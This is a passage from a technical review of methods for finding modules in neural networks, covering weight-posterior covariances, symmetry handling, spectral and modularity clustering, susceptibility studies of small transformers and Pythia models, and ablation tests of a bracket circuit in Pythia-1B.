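*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) studies how redundancy affects covariances. It samples the ordinary Bayesian posterior, whose prior is centred on zero, rather than the local posterior. In a linear network with $M$ hidden units and output $\sum_m a_mb_mx$, fitted perfectly to a line of slope $\beta$, the covariance between the two weights of a unit is $\beta/M$, so adding redundant units shrinks the covariance of each pair. Yet in experiments on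 a small regression task, the correlation matrices of both a smaller and a larger network still had intricate patterns. So small individual entries don't prove that the matrix as a whole lacks structure. But some of the paper's plots use 8 to 10 million samples from thousands of chains, compared with 800 draws for the small transformer.

Even the signs of the covariances in this work don't carry over to the local posterior. With one unit and $\beta=1$, the covariance between the two weights is +1, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit equally well and the samples include both. Samples that stay near (1, 1) have a covariance of about −0.50.

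An analyst can deal with symmetries in three ways:

- **Use functional coordinates.** The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ doesn't depend on $A$, so one can compute it for every sample and correlate its entries instead of the weights. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that the product has limited rank, which complicates training in these coordinates but doesn't matter for samples of the original weights. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, prove that a product of three or more matrices with independent entries can have covariance between any two of its entries. Correlations within one head's product are therefore weak evidence. Correlations between heads are safer, because products of independent weights from different heads are themselves independent. The products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream.
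- **Project out the symmetry.** The changes $(BW_Q,\,-B^{\top}W_K)$ span a known set of directions, and one can subtract each sample's movement along them. This is accurate only for small movements, because the symmetry follows curves. It also alters correlations within a component. Removing the flat direction from the product $ab$ leaves only movements in which $a$ and $b$ rise together, so their correlation goes from −0.99 to +1. Kobialka and colleagues project onto all the flat directions to check that the samples there follow the prior. Discarding all of them would be a mistake when looking for modules, since some reflect what the network learned.
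- **Compare with an untrained network.** Links that are equally strong at random weights don't come from training. To prevent drift, the loss should measure differences from the untrained network's own predictions. Since the covariances also depend on the sizes of the weights, a copy with its trained weights shuffled within each matrix is a useful second control. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison of this kind by Filan and colleagues, who found that the connections of trained vision networks were more modular than those of comparable random ones.

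Gains mostly avoid the problem in a transformer, because multiplying a head's output by a number isn't one of these symmetries.

### Forming the groups

The analyst now has a small table with one number per pair of components. Negative correlations also count as links, so the entries should be absolute values or norms. For example, four components $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ might have correlations of 0.6 between $p$ and $q$ and between $r$ and $s$, and 0.1 for all other pairs.

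Principal component analysis finds the patterns that explain most of this table. The first pattern gives all four components equal weight, and the second gives $p$ and $q$ one sign and $r$ and $s$ the other, which separates the groups. Perfect separation would make the patterns harder to interpret. If the 0.1 were 0, the two leading patterns would explain equal amounts of the table, and any mixture of them would be just as valid.

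Spectral clustering avoids this by using several patterns at once. It ignores each component's link to itself and divides every other link by the square root of the product of the two components' total link strengths. It then computes the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvector gives each component one coordinate, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups nearby points. Mixing the eigenvectors only rotates the points, so the groups stay the same. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, −0.75 and −0.75, and the large drop after the second suggests two groups.

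A third approach treats the table as a graph and searches for the division with the highest modularity $Q$. In the example, $Q$ is 0.25 for the two pairs, 0 for a single group and −0.25 if every component is its own group. Sixteen heads can be divided in about 10 billion ways, so larger searches use heuristics such as the Leiden algorithm. Many versions multiply the chance term in $Q$ by a resolution parameter, and lower values give fewer, larger groups. The two pairs have the highest $Q$ at any resolution between 0.5 and 3, which makes them more credible than groups that appear at only one setting. Pure noise also has divisions with positive $Q$, so the highest $Q$ must exceed the highest $Q$ for a control network.

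The graph can use the precision matrix instead of the covariances to leave out indirect links, like the one between $a$ and $c$ in the chain $a$–$b$–$c$. Noise makes every estimated entry nonzero, so statisticians add a penalty that sets weak entries exactly to zero. The strength of the penalty determines how many separate pieces remain. This is practical for gains, but for a million weights it would be easier to compute blocks of the Hessian directly, since they contain the same information in the Gaussian case.

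All these methods need a rule for the number of groups. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use description length. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million weights into rank-one pieces, each the outer product of two vectors, and then combine pieces that the model needs on the same inputs. This is dependence through joint use, not covariance. For $k$ groups the cost is

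$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2k+\alpha r_i)$$

where $s_i$ counts how often the model needs group $i$ and $r_i$ is the total rank of its pieces. Fewer groups make it cheaper to name the ones in use. But whenever the model needs any part of a group, the whole group counts, so a group of unrelated pieces is expensive. The algorithm merges groups until only one is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the cost.

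The rule still requires choosing $\alpha$, which sets how much joint use justifies a merger. With about 1,000 groups, $\alpha=5$ merges two equally common rank-one pieces if the model needs the second in at least half the cases where it needs the first, while $\alpha=45$ requires at least nine in ten. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues rarely used the clusters in their analyses, since they could usually interpret the pieces without them.

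### Components with two functions

We can add a fifth component $x$ to the example, perhaps a head that serves two circuits, with a correlation of 0.4 to each of the other four. Modularity is 0.094 whether $x$ joins $p$ and $q$ or $r$ and $s$, and only 0.031 if it stays alone. An algorithm that puts each component in only one group therefore has to assign $x$ to one of the pairs arbitrarily, and small amounts of noise decide which. The second eigenvector gives $x$ a coordinate of exactly zero, halfway between the groups, so the coordinates are worth looking at before they are turned into labels. Algorithms with overlapping or partial membership can keep $x$ linked to both groups.

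A better solution may be to use components smaller than heads. If a head does two jobs with different parts of its matrices, the parts can then join different groups. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that heads are also poor units because the rank-one pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. In the model it studies, for instance, attention to previous tokens is spread over more than one head. Grouping whole heads could at best show that those heads belong together.

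It is less clear that the smaller pieces are the right ones. Repeating the decomposition with a different random seed gave an average similarity of 0.28 between each rank-one piece and its closest match, on a scale where 1 means identical. That is well above the 0.01 for untrained pieces but far from agreement. The researchers suggest there may be many equally good decompositions instead of one true set. If so, differences between runs wouldn't necessarily be errors, but an analyst couldn't treat the groups from any single run as the network's only modules.

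### Why modular networks should have more flat directions

In 2024 Bushnaq and colleagues proposed finding modules by counting flat directions, along which the weights can move freely, instead of computing covariances. Suppose a network consists of two modules that share no variables, and each has some flat directions. Moving one module's weights can't affect the other module, so all these directions remain available together and their numbers add. If the second module takes a variable from the first as input, only movements of the first module that preserve this variable are sure to leave the second unaffected. Each additional shared variable adds a constraint.

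Other things being equal, a more modular network has more flat directions and a lower local learning coefficient. The theory behind that coefficient predicts that learning favours low values, so training should favour modular networks. The assumption that other things are equal is the weak point, because the argument holds the weights between the modules fixed, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that non-modular solutions might be more numerous or have other advantages.

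The argument also implies a way to measure how separate two modules are. Suppose we ignore increases in loss below a cutoff ε. A connection of strength $w$ then has no noticeable effect if $w$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and above that its cost in flat directions is proportional to

$$\log\frac{w}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the logarithmic penalty for a connection of strength 0.1 is half that for one of strength 1, so two connections of strength 0.1 add the same penalty as one of strength 1. The best division into modules minimises the sum of these penalties over all connections between modules, so it favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. The derivation assumes that the connections constrain the weights independently, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect such independence to be rare.

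The interaction basis is a set of coordinates for measuring the connections in a network. In each layer, one finds the principal components of the activations, drops those that hardly vary, and rescales the rest to equal variance. One then rotates the coordinates to line up with the directions that most affect the output, and drops those with no effect. Apart from special cases, invertible linear changes to a layer's activations don't change the result, so the method removes many symmetries before any grouping. But like the Kronecker-factored approximation, the derivation ignores cross-curvature between layers, where a link between a previous-token head and an induction head would appear.

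Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that considers each layer's effect on the next layer instead of on the output. They measured how much each feature influenced the features in the next layer, took logarithms of these measurements as the theory suggests, and searched for modules with the Leiden algorithm.

The results on small networks were mixed. Transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113 represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, which should form separate modules. The algorithm mostly separated the frequencies in one network, chosen as the clearest of five, after the researchers lowered the resolution from 1 to 0.5. The groups in the other four were less clear. In an image classifier, the new coordinates isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. Setting this direction to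 its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the direction had that function.

The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions between features while raising the loss by less than 0.1, but ordinary principal components did almost as well. The features were no easier to interpret, and the researchers found no evidence of modules in either GPT-2 small or the much smaller TinyStories-1M. This is only weak evidence that language models lack modules, because the algorithm was unreliable even where the researchers knew what to expect. The evidence also concerns interactions between activations, not weight covariances. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues suspect that the main fault was assuming that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The rank-one decomposition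 of 2026 drops this assumption by allowing more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns.

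## What has been found in trained networks

The direct test of the method would be to sample the weights of a trained network, group its components by the size of their blocks in Σ, and compare the groups with a circuit that researchers have found by other means. None of the studies discussed below does this. The small two-layer transformer would be a natural place to start, since researchers have already identified its induction heads.

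In the closest earlier result, from 2021, the covariances between the weights of image classifiers had structure mainly in early or convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and neighbouring weights in a filter act on neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values. Some of the structure could therefore come from the images, just as correlated inputs linked the two mechanisms. The result also only shows which layers have structure, and doesn't identify groups of components that share a function.

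All the other results use covariances or averages of losses. Only the studies that group components could have found modules, because the others group inputs.

### Sorting the heads of a small transformer

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) provides independent labels for checking a grouping of heads in the small transformer. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues called a head a previous-token or current-token head if it strongly and systematically attends to that token, and used an established criterion for induction heads. These criteria identified the four heads of the induction circuit and one current-token head, 0:5. They called the other eleven multigram heads, because ablating them mainly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with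 gaps.

The same researchers also tried to sort the heads without inspecting each one. They estimated each head's local learning coefficient at checkpoints throughout training, varying only that head's weights. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped the resulting curves, and the groups matched the head types. In the second layer, the heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams, while those with lower coefficients followed simple rules such as induction or closing brackets.

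The components in each of these groups share only a similar history. Two heads that each memorised many unrelated phrases would probably have similar curves even if neither depended on the other.

The curves also depend on the data. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but head 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. As predicted, the tokens for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters.

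Wang and colleagues also measured the heads' coefficients on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. Early in training, the results were close to those for ordinary text. They diverged at about the time the previous-token heads formed, and the multigram heads in the first layer were among those whose coefficients had the largest relative decrease. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence of a circuit in which multigram heads in both layers work together to predict more complex sequences. The coefficients show only that separate heads changed at around the same time, so the case for a circuit also depends on the other techniques in the paper.

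### The induction circuit in a second principal component

Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to look for groups of heads at the end of training. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their text datasets and made a matrix for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1, then applied principal component analysis. Any groups this finds are groups of components, formed from covariances between losses.

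One check on the estimates compared the average of the single-token values for each dataset with the response measured when that dataset made up 10% of the data. The correlation was 0.958, and the slope was 9.79, where 10 was expected. Drawing new sets of tokens ten times changed the main components very little.

The first principal component explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. All heads have the same sign in this component, so it doesn't divide them into groups. Tokens that finish words, close brackets or complete a repeated pattern are at one end, and spaces and tokens that start words are at the other. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. At least some of the agreement between heads may come from the estimator, which adds the same pattern to every head's responses.

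The second component explained 1.83% and 0.39% of the variance, but this was 39% and 45% of the variance left unexplained by the first component. It had positive values for heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7, and negative values for the other eleven. In the data, it contrasted induction patterns with word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit helps to predict induction patterns, while the remaining heads tend to suppress them. They trained three more networks from different random seeds and report that the second component identified the circuit in all of them.

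The number of labelled heads differs between the networks, so saying that the method found five heads four times would slightly overstate the result.

| Network | Labelled heads, first layer | Labelled heads, second layer | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | 1 in 1,568 |
| Seed 2 | 0:1, 0:6 | 1:0 | 1 in 224 |
| Seed 3 | 0:2, 0:4 | 1:6 | 1 in 224 |
| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3, 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | 1 in 1,568 |

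The last column assumes that the group sizes are fixed and that heads are assigned to groups by chance. For seed 1, there are 56 ways to choose three of eight heads and 28 ways to choose two of eight, which gives 56 × 28 = 1,568 combinations. Some division was certain to appear, because the first component has the same sign for every head and the second must be orthogonal to it, so the evidence lies in which heads ended up on each side.

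The probability for seed 1 doesn't account for the choice of component. Each layer has seven components after the first, and an analyst who could pick the best one in each layer would have up to a 1 in 32 chance of an exact match. But if the researchers chose the second component using seed 1 alone, they had no such choice in the other three networks, and the chance of an exact match in all three is about 1 in 79 million.

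Baker and colleagues count 0:5, a current-token head, as part of the induction circuit, although the textbook circuit has no such head. If 0:5 is excluded, the second component in seed 1 contains the four correct heads and one wrong one. The chance that random groups of the same sizes would match the circuit at least that well is 1 in 261. For the other three networks together, the chance is about 1 in 270,000, so the result hardly depends on whether 0:5 is counted.

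The sign of a head's value separates the induction circuit from the other heads only when the layers are analysed separately. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues put all sixteen heads of the same network into one matrix. The second component then had mostly positive values in the first layer and mostly negative values in the second. The previous-token and current-token heads still had the largest values in the first layer, and the induction heads were the least negative in the second. The other three networks had the same pattern.

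A separate analysis of each layer compares heads only with others in the same layer, so it can't show that a previous-token head belongs with an induction head. Baker and colleagues connect the two because the second component in both layers involves the same contrast in the data. This is good evidence that these heads all respond unusually to induction patterns, but not that their weights vary together.

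Another analysis by Baker and colleagues divides the circuit differently. They combined the responses of all heads to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints, and the first three components explained 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The second component had a large positive value for head 0:1 and negative values for the six multigram heads in the second layer. The third put head 0:5 on one side and both induction heads on the other. This analysis therefore separates the induction heads from the multigram heads in the same layer, but it doesn't group the whole circuit together.

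In the single-token analysis, the third component may reflect bracket matching. It is positive for five heads, including all three that Wang and colleagues had linked to closing brackets by ablation (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5). Five heads chosen at random from the sixteen would include all three about once in 56 tries. Baker and colleagues consider this match less clear than the one for induction, partly because the role of head 1:4, another of the five, is uncertain.

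The susceptibilities also contain information that ablation, which takes less compute, doesn't provide. For the two heads and two datasets that Baker and colleagues compared in detail, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss when they ablated the head. Ablation results for single tokens therefore can't confirm an interpretation of those tokens' susceptibilities.

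Susceptibilities can help explain what a head responds to. Head 0:1, for instance, had an unusually negative response to computer code. A little under a third of the gap in negative susceptibility between heads 0:1 and 0:0 came from 0:1's stronger response to the space token, which is very common in code.

### Groups of tokens in the same transformer

The same matrix can be used to group tokens instead of heads. Wang and colleagues gave each token in its context sixteen coordinates, one for each head, and plotted the results with UMAP, which places points on a map so that close neighbours stay close. They repeated this at several stages of training.

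The map is long and thin because a single component explains 95% of the variance. Different kinds of tokens are mixed together early in training, but by the end, word endings, numbers, brackets and induction patterns occupy different regions. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Other measures show the induction circuit developing over the same period, which supports the claim that this part of the map reflects the circuit.

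Wang and colleagues also found a structure they hadn't been looking for, a fin on the side of the map formed by some of the spacing tokens, which had split off from the rest earlier in training. These tokens are mostly spaces that follow other spaces, and those farther out along the fin tend to have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. The researchers think the network has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads.

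The research does not explain how the counting works, and because the fin is a group of inputs, it doesn't show which components would be responsible. A network could also respond gradually to longer runs of spaces without having a dedicated counter. The tokenizer matters too, since it splits long runs into single spaces that a different tokenizer would merge. Still, the overall layout was very similar in all four networks, even though different heads handle induction in each, so a map of tokens may be more reproducible than a list of heads.

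### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues also grouped inputs. Their matrix for Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, covers 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text. They grouped these 780,000 tokens by the similarity of their susceptibilities.

The clustering method first links each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. It then looks for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's total link strength that leads out of the group. To find one, the algorithm starts at a random token and ranks the tokens around it by how often they are visited by a random walk that occasionally jumps back to the start. It then cuts the ranking where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance. If the best cut includes nearly every token the walk reached, the start was in the dense middle of the data, and the algorithm discards that region.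 It also discards groups of fewer than 20 tokens. After many repetitions, 510 clusters remained.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in different clusters from one that marks italics, as does an opening bracket after a function name from one that introduces option (a) in a list. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same use, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Baker and colleagues had already seen a simple case of the first kind in the smaller transformer, where the responses of head 0:0 to the token "to" formed two separate peaks, one for the English word and one for a typesetting command.

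The language model Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30, a single theme described more than 90% of the members of most clusters. Some clusters also follow one another in the text. In web pages, for example, separate clusters cover the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the start of the closing tag. Gordon and colleagues suggest that such sequences reflect interacting structure in the model, but the format of web pages would produce this order even if the model handled every position independently.

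### The control with plain noise

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the local posterior was necessary. They set $t$ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling, so the weights receive only random noise and the pull towards their trained values. They then computed the covariances between losses as before and ran the same clustering algorithm.

| | Local posterior | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
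| Variance explained by the first component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variety of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

With noise alone, different components responded much more alike, so the control was worse at telling them apart. It also lost some of the finer distinctions between tokens, such as the separate clusters for opening and closing quotation marks. Few studies in this area include such a control, and the result is good evidence that the loss term contributes something.

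The 288 clusters that remain under plain noise are just as informative. Plain noise varies each weight independently, as in Gan and Isola's noisy copies, so the covariances in Σ between different weights are zero. The losses on two tokens can still covary because both depend on the same weights. More than half the original number of clusters therefore appeared without the weights moving together, so clusters of tokens can't by themselves be evidence for modules made of weights that fluctuate together.

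It also isn't clear how the loss term improves the clusters. Gordon and colleagues used $t=3$ and $\gamma=300$. By the Gaussian formula, the loss then reduces the variance by half or more only along directions with a curvature of at least 100, and has little effect along directions with a curvature much below that. Perhaps a few directions with very high curvature are enough to distinguish the components. Or the trained weights may not have been at a minimum, and the samples drifted downhill, which would also make them differ from plain noise. A control with this drift but no curvature could help to separate these explanations.

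### Agreement with sparse autoencoders and larger models

As an outside check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. No sparse autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used ones trained on three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer.

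They sampled up to 30 examples from each cluster and tested whether a feature was at least as active at the token in question as at 90% of the positions around it. A feature that passed on at least 80% of the examples counted as a match. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). Most matching features passed on fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters, so they weren't simply active everywhere.

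This agreement is encouraging, particularly between two different models, but it is easy to overrate. Many clusters contain a single token in one kind of context, and a feature for such a token would be unsurprising among nearly 100,000. The match rate for the 288 noise clusters would be a useful comparison. Low agreement wouldn't have been strong evidence against the clusters either, because, as Gordon and colleagues point out, several features are normally active on one token, whereas their method puts a token in only one cluster.

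The researchers also repeated the analysis on five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. The algorithm found only 241 to 358 clusters, mostly for patterns already present in the smallest model, although larger models might be expected to distinguish more patterns. The researchers suggest several reasons: sampling is harder with more weights, distances become noisier with more components, and a model that responds to more patterns may have less sharply separated clusters.

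The original 510 clusters had conductance well below 1 in the larger models, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Tokens from the same cluster therefore still tended to have similar responses, though this is a much weaker requirement than finding the clusters again from scratch. Some of the similarity must also come from the text itself, since all the models were trained on the same data.

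### The loss kernel on arithmetic and images

The studies so far relate losses to attention heads, but the loss kernel of Adam and colleagues compares the losses on two inputs directly, so its groups always consist of inputs. They first tested it on a problem where they had some idea of the right answer. They trained a two-layer transformer until it made no errors at adding and dividing whole numbers modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. They then computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task.

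The kernel separated the two tasks. Covariances between an addition and a division problem were close to zero, while those within a task were often much larger. On a UMAP map, the tasks formed two distinct clusters, with a small third one for problems that divide zero, where the answer is always zero. In a related test, Adam and colleagues reduced the average rise in each input's loss to a single score. A random input from one task scored higher than a random input from the other 93.1% of the time. The score uses average losses, so it doesn't test the covariances.

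Their theorem predicts this result for tasks that use separate weights, but they don't know whether the network solves the tasks with separate mechanisms. They also gave each task its own input tokens to encourage separation. The weights that represent those tokens affect only one task, so random changes to those weights would produce covariance within each task and none between tasks, even if the tasks shared the rest of the network. Using the same tokens for numbers in both tasks would be a harder test.

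They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand categories, using 10,000 images it hadn't been trained on. The images most correlated with a given image often shared its colour, texture, shape or content. On the map, animals were separate from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and the animals were further divided into dogs, primates, birds and other groups. The correlation matrix had blocks similar to those in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meaning.

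The map omits links between images with the same label, so its larger regions don't simply come from identical labels. The kernel had no coherent structure before training, and the broad division between animals and objects appeared before the finer ones, so the structure comes from what the network learned and not just from the images. But a network that used the same components for every category could still treat two breeds of dog more similarly than a dog and a car. The result therefore supports the kernel as a measure of similarity but doesn't show whether the classifier has modules for animals or objects.

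### Networks trained on physical data

Hitchcock and colleagues follow individual susceptibilities over training, in networks whose data they understand well enough to interpret the result. They do not group weights, components or inputs.

The researchers' first network is a transformer with 15 million weights that generates 16-by-16 grids, one site at a time. Every grid in its training data contains a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top, a property called percolation. The density of occupied sites ranged from 0.35 to 0.6 before grids were selected for having such a path. They estimated how the loss at each density would respond to a small change in that density.

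The response of the total loss mostly reflected how close the density was to the middle of the training range. The response was negative below a density of about 0.475 and positive above it, and it shrank towards zero as training went on. Most sites can be either empty or occupied without affecting whether a path exists, so they dominate the total and hide what the network is learning about paths. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore also calculated the contribution of critical sites, which must be occupied given the sites the network has already processed. This contribution was positive at every density, which suggested that sparser grids would make percolation easier to learn, and retraining on different mixtures of densities confirmed this.

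The second network predicts the motion of particles that fall and collide in a box. The researchers considered a shift in the data towards states with stronger collisions. They treated all the attention heads as one component, because information can pass between particles only through attention. Early in training, the heads' susceptibility was positive, meaning that the shift would raise their average loss. It later quickly became negative, at the same time as the network's errors on colliding particles fell. When all the weights could vary, the susceptibility stayed flat, with no clear change of sign.

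This example shows that restricting the samples to one component can reveal a change that the whole network's response hides. Hitchcock and colleagues chose the heads in advance, so their result doesn't show that the heads form a module. They did not systematically test how much the results depend on the sampler's settings. Comparing the heads with other sets of weights of similar size would show whether the signal is specific to attention.

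## Testing the groups by intervention

A clustering algorithm returns groups even when a network has no modules, so an analyst needs tests that the groups could fail. The table lists six, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What success would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same groups appear with other seeds and sampler settings | The groups aren't noise | Artefacts of the architecture or the estimator, which recur every time |
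| The method finds modules that researchers planted | The method can work | Whether ordinary training produces such modules |
| The groups match a known circuit | The groups reflect some real difference between components | Circuits nobody has labelled, and other reasons for the match |
| Ablating one component harms the predicted behaviour | The behaviour depends on that component | Backups, and which components work together |
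| Ablating a group has a different effect from the sum of its members' separate effects | The members depend on each other for that behaviour | Links that matter only for small changes to the weights |
| Changing the training data changes the predicted structure | The measurements predict what training produces | Which components belong together |

Changing the training data comes last because it tests a prediction about a network that hasn't been trained yet. Joint ablation is the better test of which components form a group.

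### What the weaker tests leave open

Stability is necessary, but a result can be stable under some changes to the method and not others. Ji and colleagues halved and doubled the two main settings of their sampler on Pythia-1B, and the ranking of 18 components by estimated local learning coefficient barely changed (rank correlations of 0.975 to 1.000). But when they gave every weight the same amount of noise, instead of noise in proportion to the typical size of weights in its matrix, the ranking of all 144 components had a correlation of only 0.72 with the original.

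Planted modules have a known right answer, but they are usually easy to find. For example, Elliott and Murfet's lattice had a wall, and Adam and colleagues gave each arithmetic task its own tokens. A harder test would include mechanisms with correlated inputs and components that back each other up, because the small examples suggest that covariance fails in these cases.

Matching human labels is also weak evidence, because induction heads differ from other heads in where they attend, how their weights developed and which tokens they affect. Many statistics could therefore separate them without measuring whether they work together. The split that Baker and colleagues found between the induction circuit and the other heads is very unlikely to be chance, but any of these differences could have produced it. A fair comparison would check whether simpler groupings, such as by weight size or the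 effect of single ablations, match the labels equally well.

The labels can also be misleading. In Pythia-1B, a linear probe could decode the nesting depth of brackets from an early layer before any training, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, so decoding a variable doesn't show that the network has learned to use it. Roles also change during training. On strings with two types of bracket, removing head 7:4, which Ji and colleagues include in their bracket circuit, lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket early in training but slightly raised that preference at the end.

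Ablation is more direct, but there are too many groups to test them all. With 144 components, there are 10,296 pairs and nearly 4 trillion groups of eight. So a method would be useful even if all it did was propose good candidates for joint ablation.

None of the six tests checks a weight covariance itself. To do that, one could move the weights of component A by a small amount $u$, hold them there, and train the other weights with the same pull towards $w^*$. In the Gaussian case, the weights of component B should shift by

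$$\Sigma_{BA}\,\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\,u$$

In the network with output $a+b$, $t=100$ and $\gamma=1$, raising $a$ by 0.1 should make $b$ fall by 0.099. None of the studies discussed here includes this test.

### A bracket circuit found without geometry

Ji and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of local geometry with ablation. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets, as in "( [ ] )". The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, and its developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and closing the most recently opened one. Because the correct contents of the stack are known at every position, the researchers could check what the network represents.

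Pythia-1B is mediocre at this task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction is correct at 59.5% of positions where a closing bracket comes next. When it is wrong, it mostly predicts an opening bracket, which is usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The researchers looked for the circuit without using any geometry. They set the output of each component to zero in turn. Then they started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its usual preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They used attention patterns, probes and more targeted interventions to assign roles to 26 components in five stages: encoding the current bracket, updating the stack, reading the type that needs closing, converting it into a closing bracket and adjusting the final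 prediction.

To test the circuit, the researchers identified 24 directions in the activations that encode the stack and deleted them from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This result is much stronger evidence than a label based on attention patterns, because it shows that the model uses the stack information.

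Ji and colleagues then measured the geometry of each component by moving only that component's weights. They used the estimated local learning coefficient and the Fisher trace, which adds up the curvature over all the component's weights. Since only one component moves at a time, neither measure can show which components move together.

At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between the estimated coefficients and the effects of ablation was 0.64 across all 144 components, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs. The coefficients correlated at 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so sampling added almost nothing to the ranking.

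The agreement was much weaker for brackets in natural text, with a correlation of 0.16 overall and −0.18 among heads. The natural sample had only 177 scored positions, and the researchers hadn't identified a circuit on such text. The correlations also depend on the choice of coordinates. With the same absolute noise on every weight, they were 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. Agreement was lower on natural text with both choices, but the values 0.64 and 0.16 aren't fixed properties of the model.

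### A trend shared by the whole model

Ji and colleagues used the checkpoints to test whether a component's geometry changes when its importance changes. For each component, they correlated changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablation, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

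Most of this agreement isn't specific to the component. When the researchers replaced each component's own ablation effects with the median over all components, the correlation was still 0.50. With the effects of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. Some of the agreement is specific, since a component's own effects gave a higher correlation than the typical substitute in 82% of cases. But the median correlation was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the other 118, so the Fisher trace hardly distinguishes the circuit from the rest of the model.

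One of the study's more specific measures is the gain Fisher, the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's whole output up or down. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with the component's own ablation effects and 0.12 with the median over all components. The high correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because scaling an output down slightly is already a small ablation.

The number of directions that the data constrain correlated at 0.40 with the component's own effects and at 0.13 with the median. The correlation was 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside it, where the count would be most useful. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components become more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't increase the count.

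### Curvature and joint ablation for pairs

Finding modules requires information about pairs or larger groups of components. Ji and colleagues therefore selected 43 pairs based on the circuit, including every pair of the eight heads in layer 0, and 43 control pairs matched for component types and distance between layers. They scaled the outputs of both components in each pair by small amounts and measured interaction curvature, which is the size of the part of the predictions' joint response that no combination of the two separate responses could produce.

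One of their examples shows how this differs from covariance. Suppose that scaling two components' outputs by $1+a$ and $1+b$ changes the scores of eight possible tokens by $ax+by+\kappa abz$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each +1 or −1 and together identify the token. If the tokens were equally likely before, the change in predictions, measured as a divergence, is

$$K(a,b)=\log\cosh a+\log\cosh b+\log\cosh(\kappa ab)$$

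Ablating a component sets its $a$ or $b$ to −1. With $\kappa=2$, ablating either component changes the predictions by 0.43, while ablating both changes them by 2.19. The Fisher matrix is the identity for every $\kappa$, so it doesn't reveal the link. The covariance between $a$ and $b$ is also exactly zero, because changing the sign of $a$ leaves $K$ the same. Interaction curvature does reveal the link, because it equals $\kappa^2$. Covariance also missed the perfect backup with output $a+b-ab$, where the Hessian was singular. The Hessian is nonsingular in this example, so covariance can miss a link even without flat directions.

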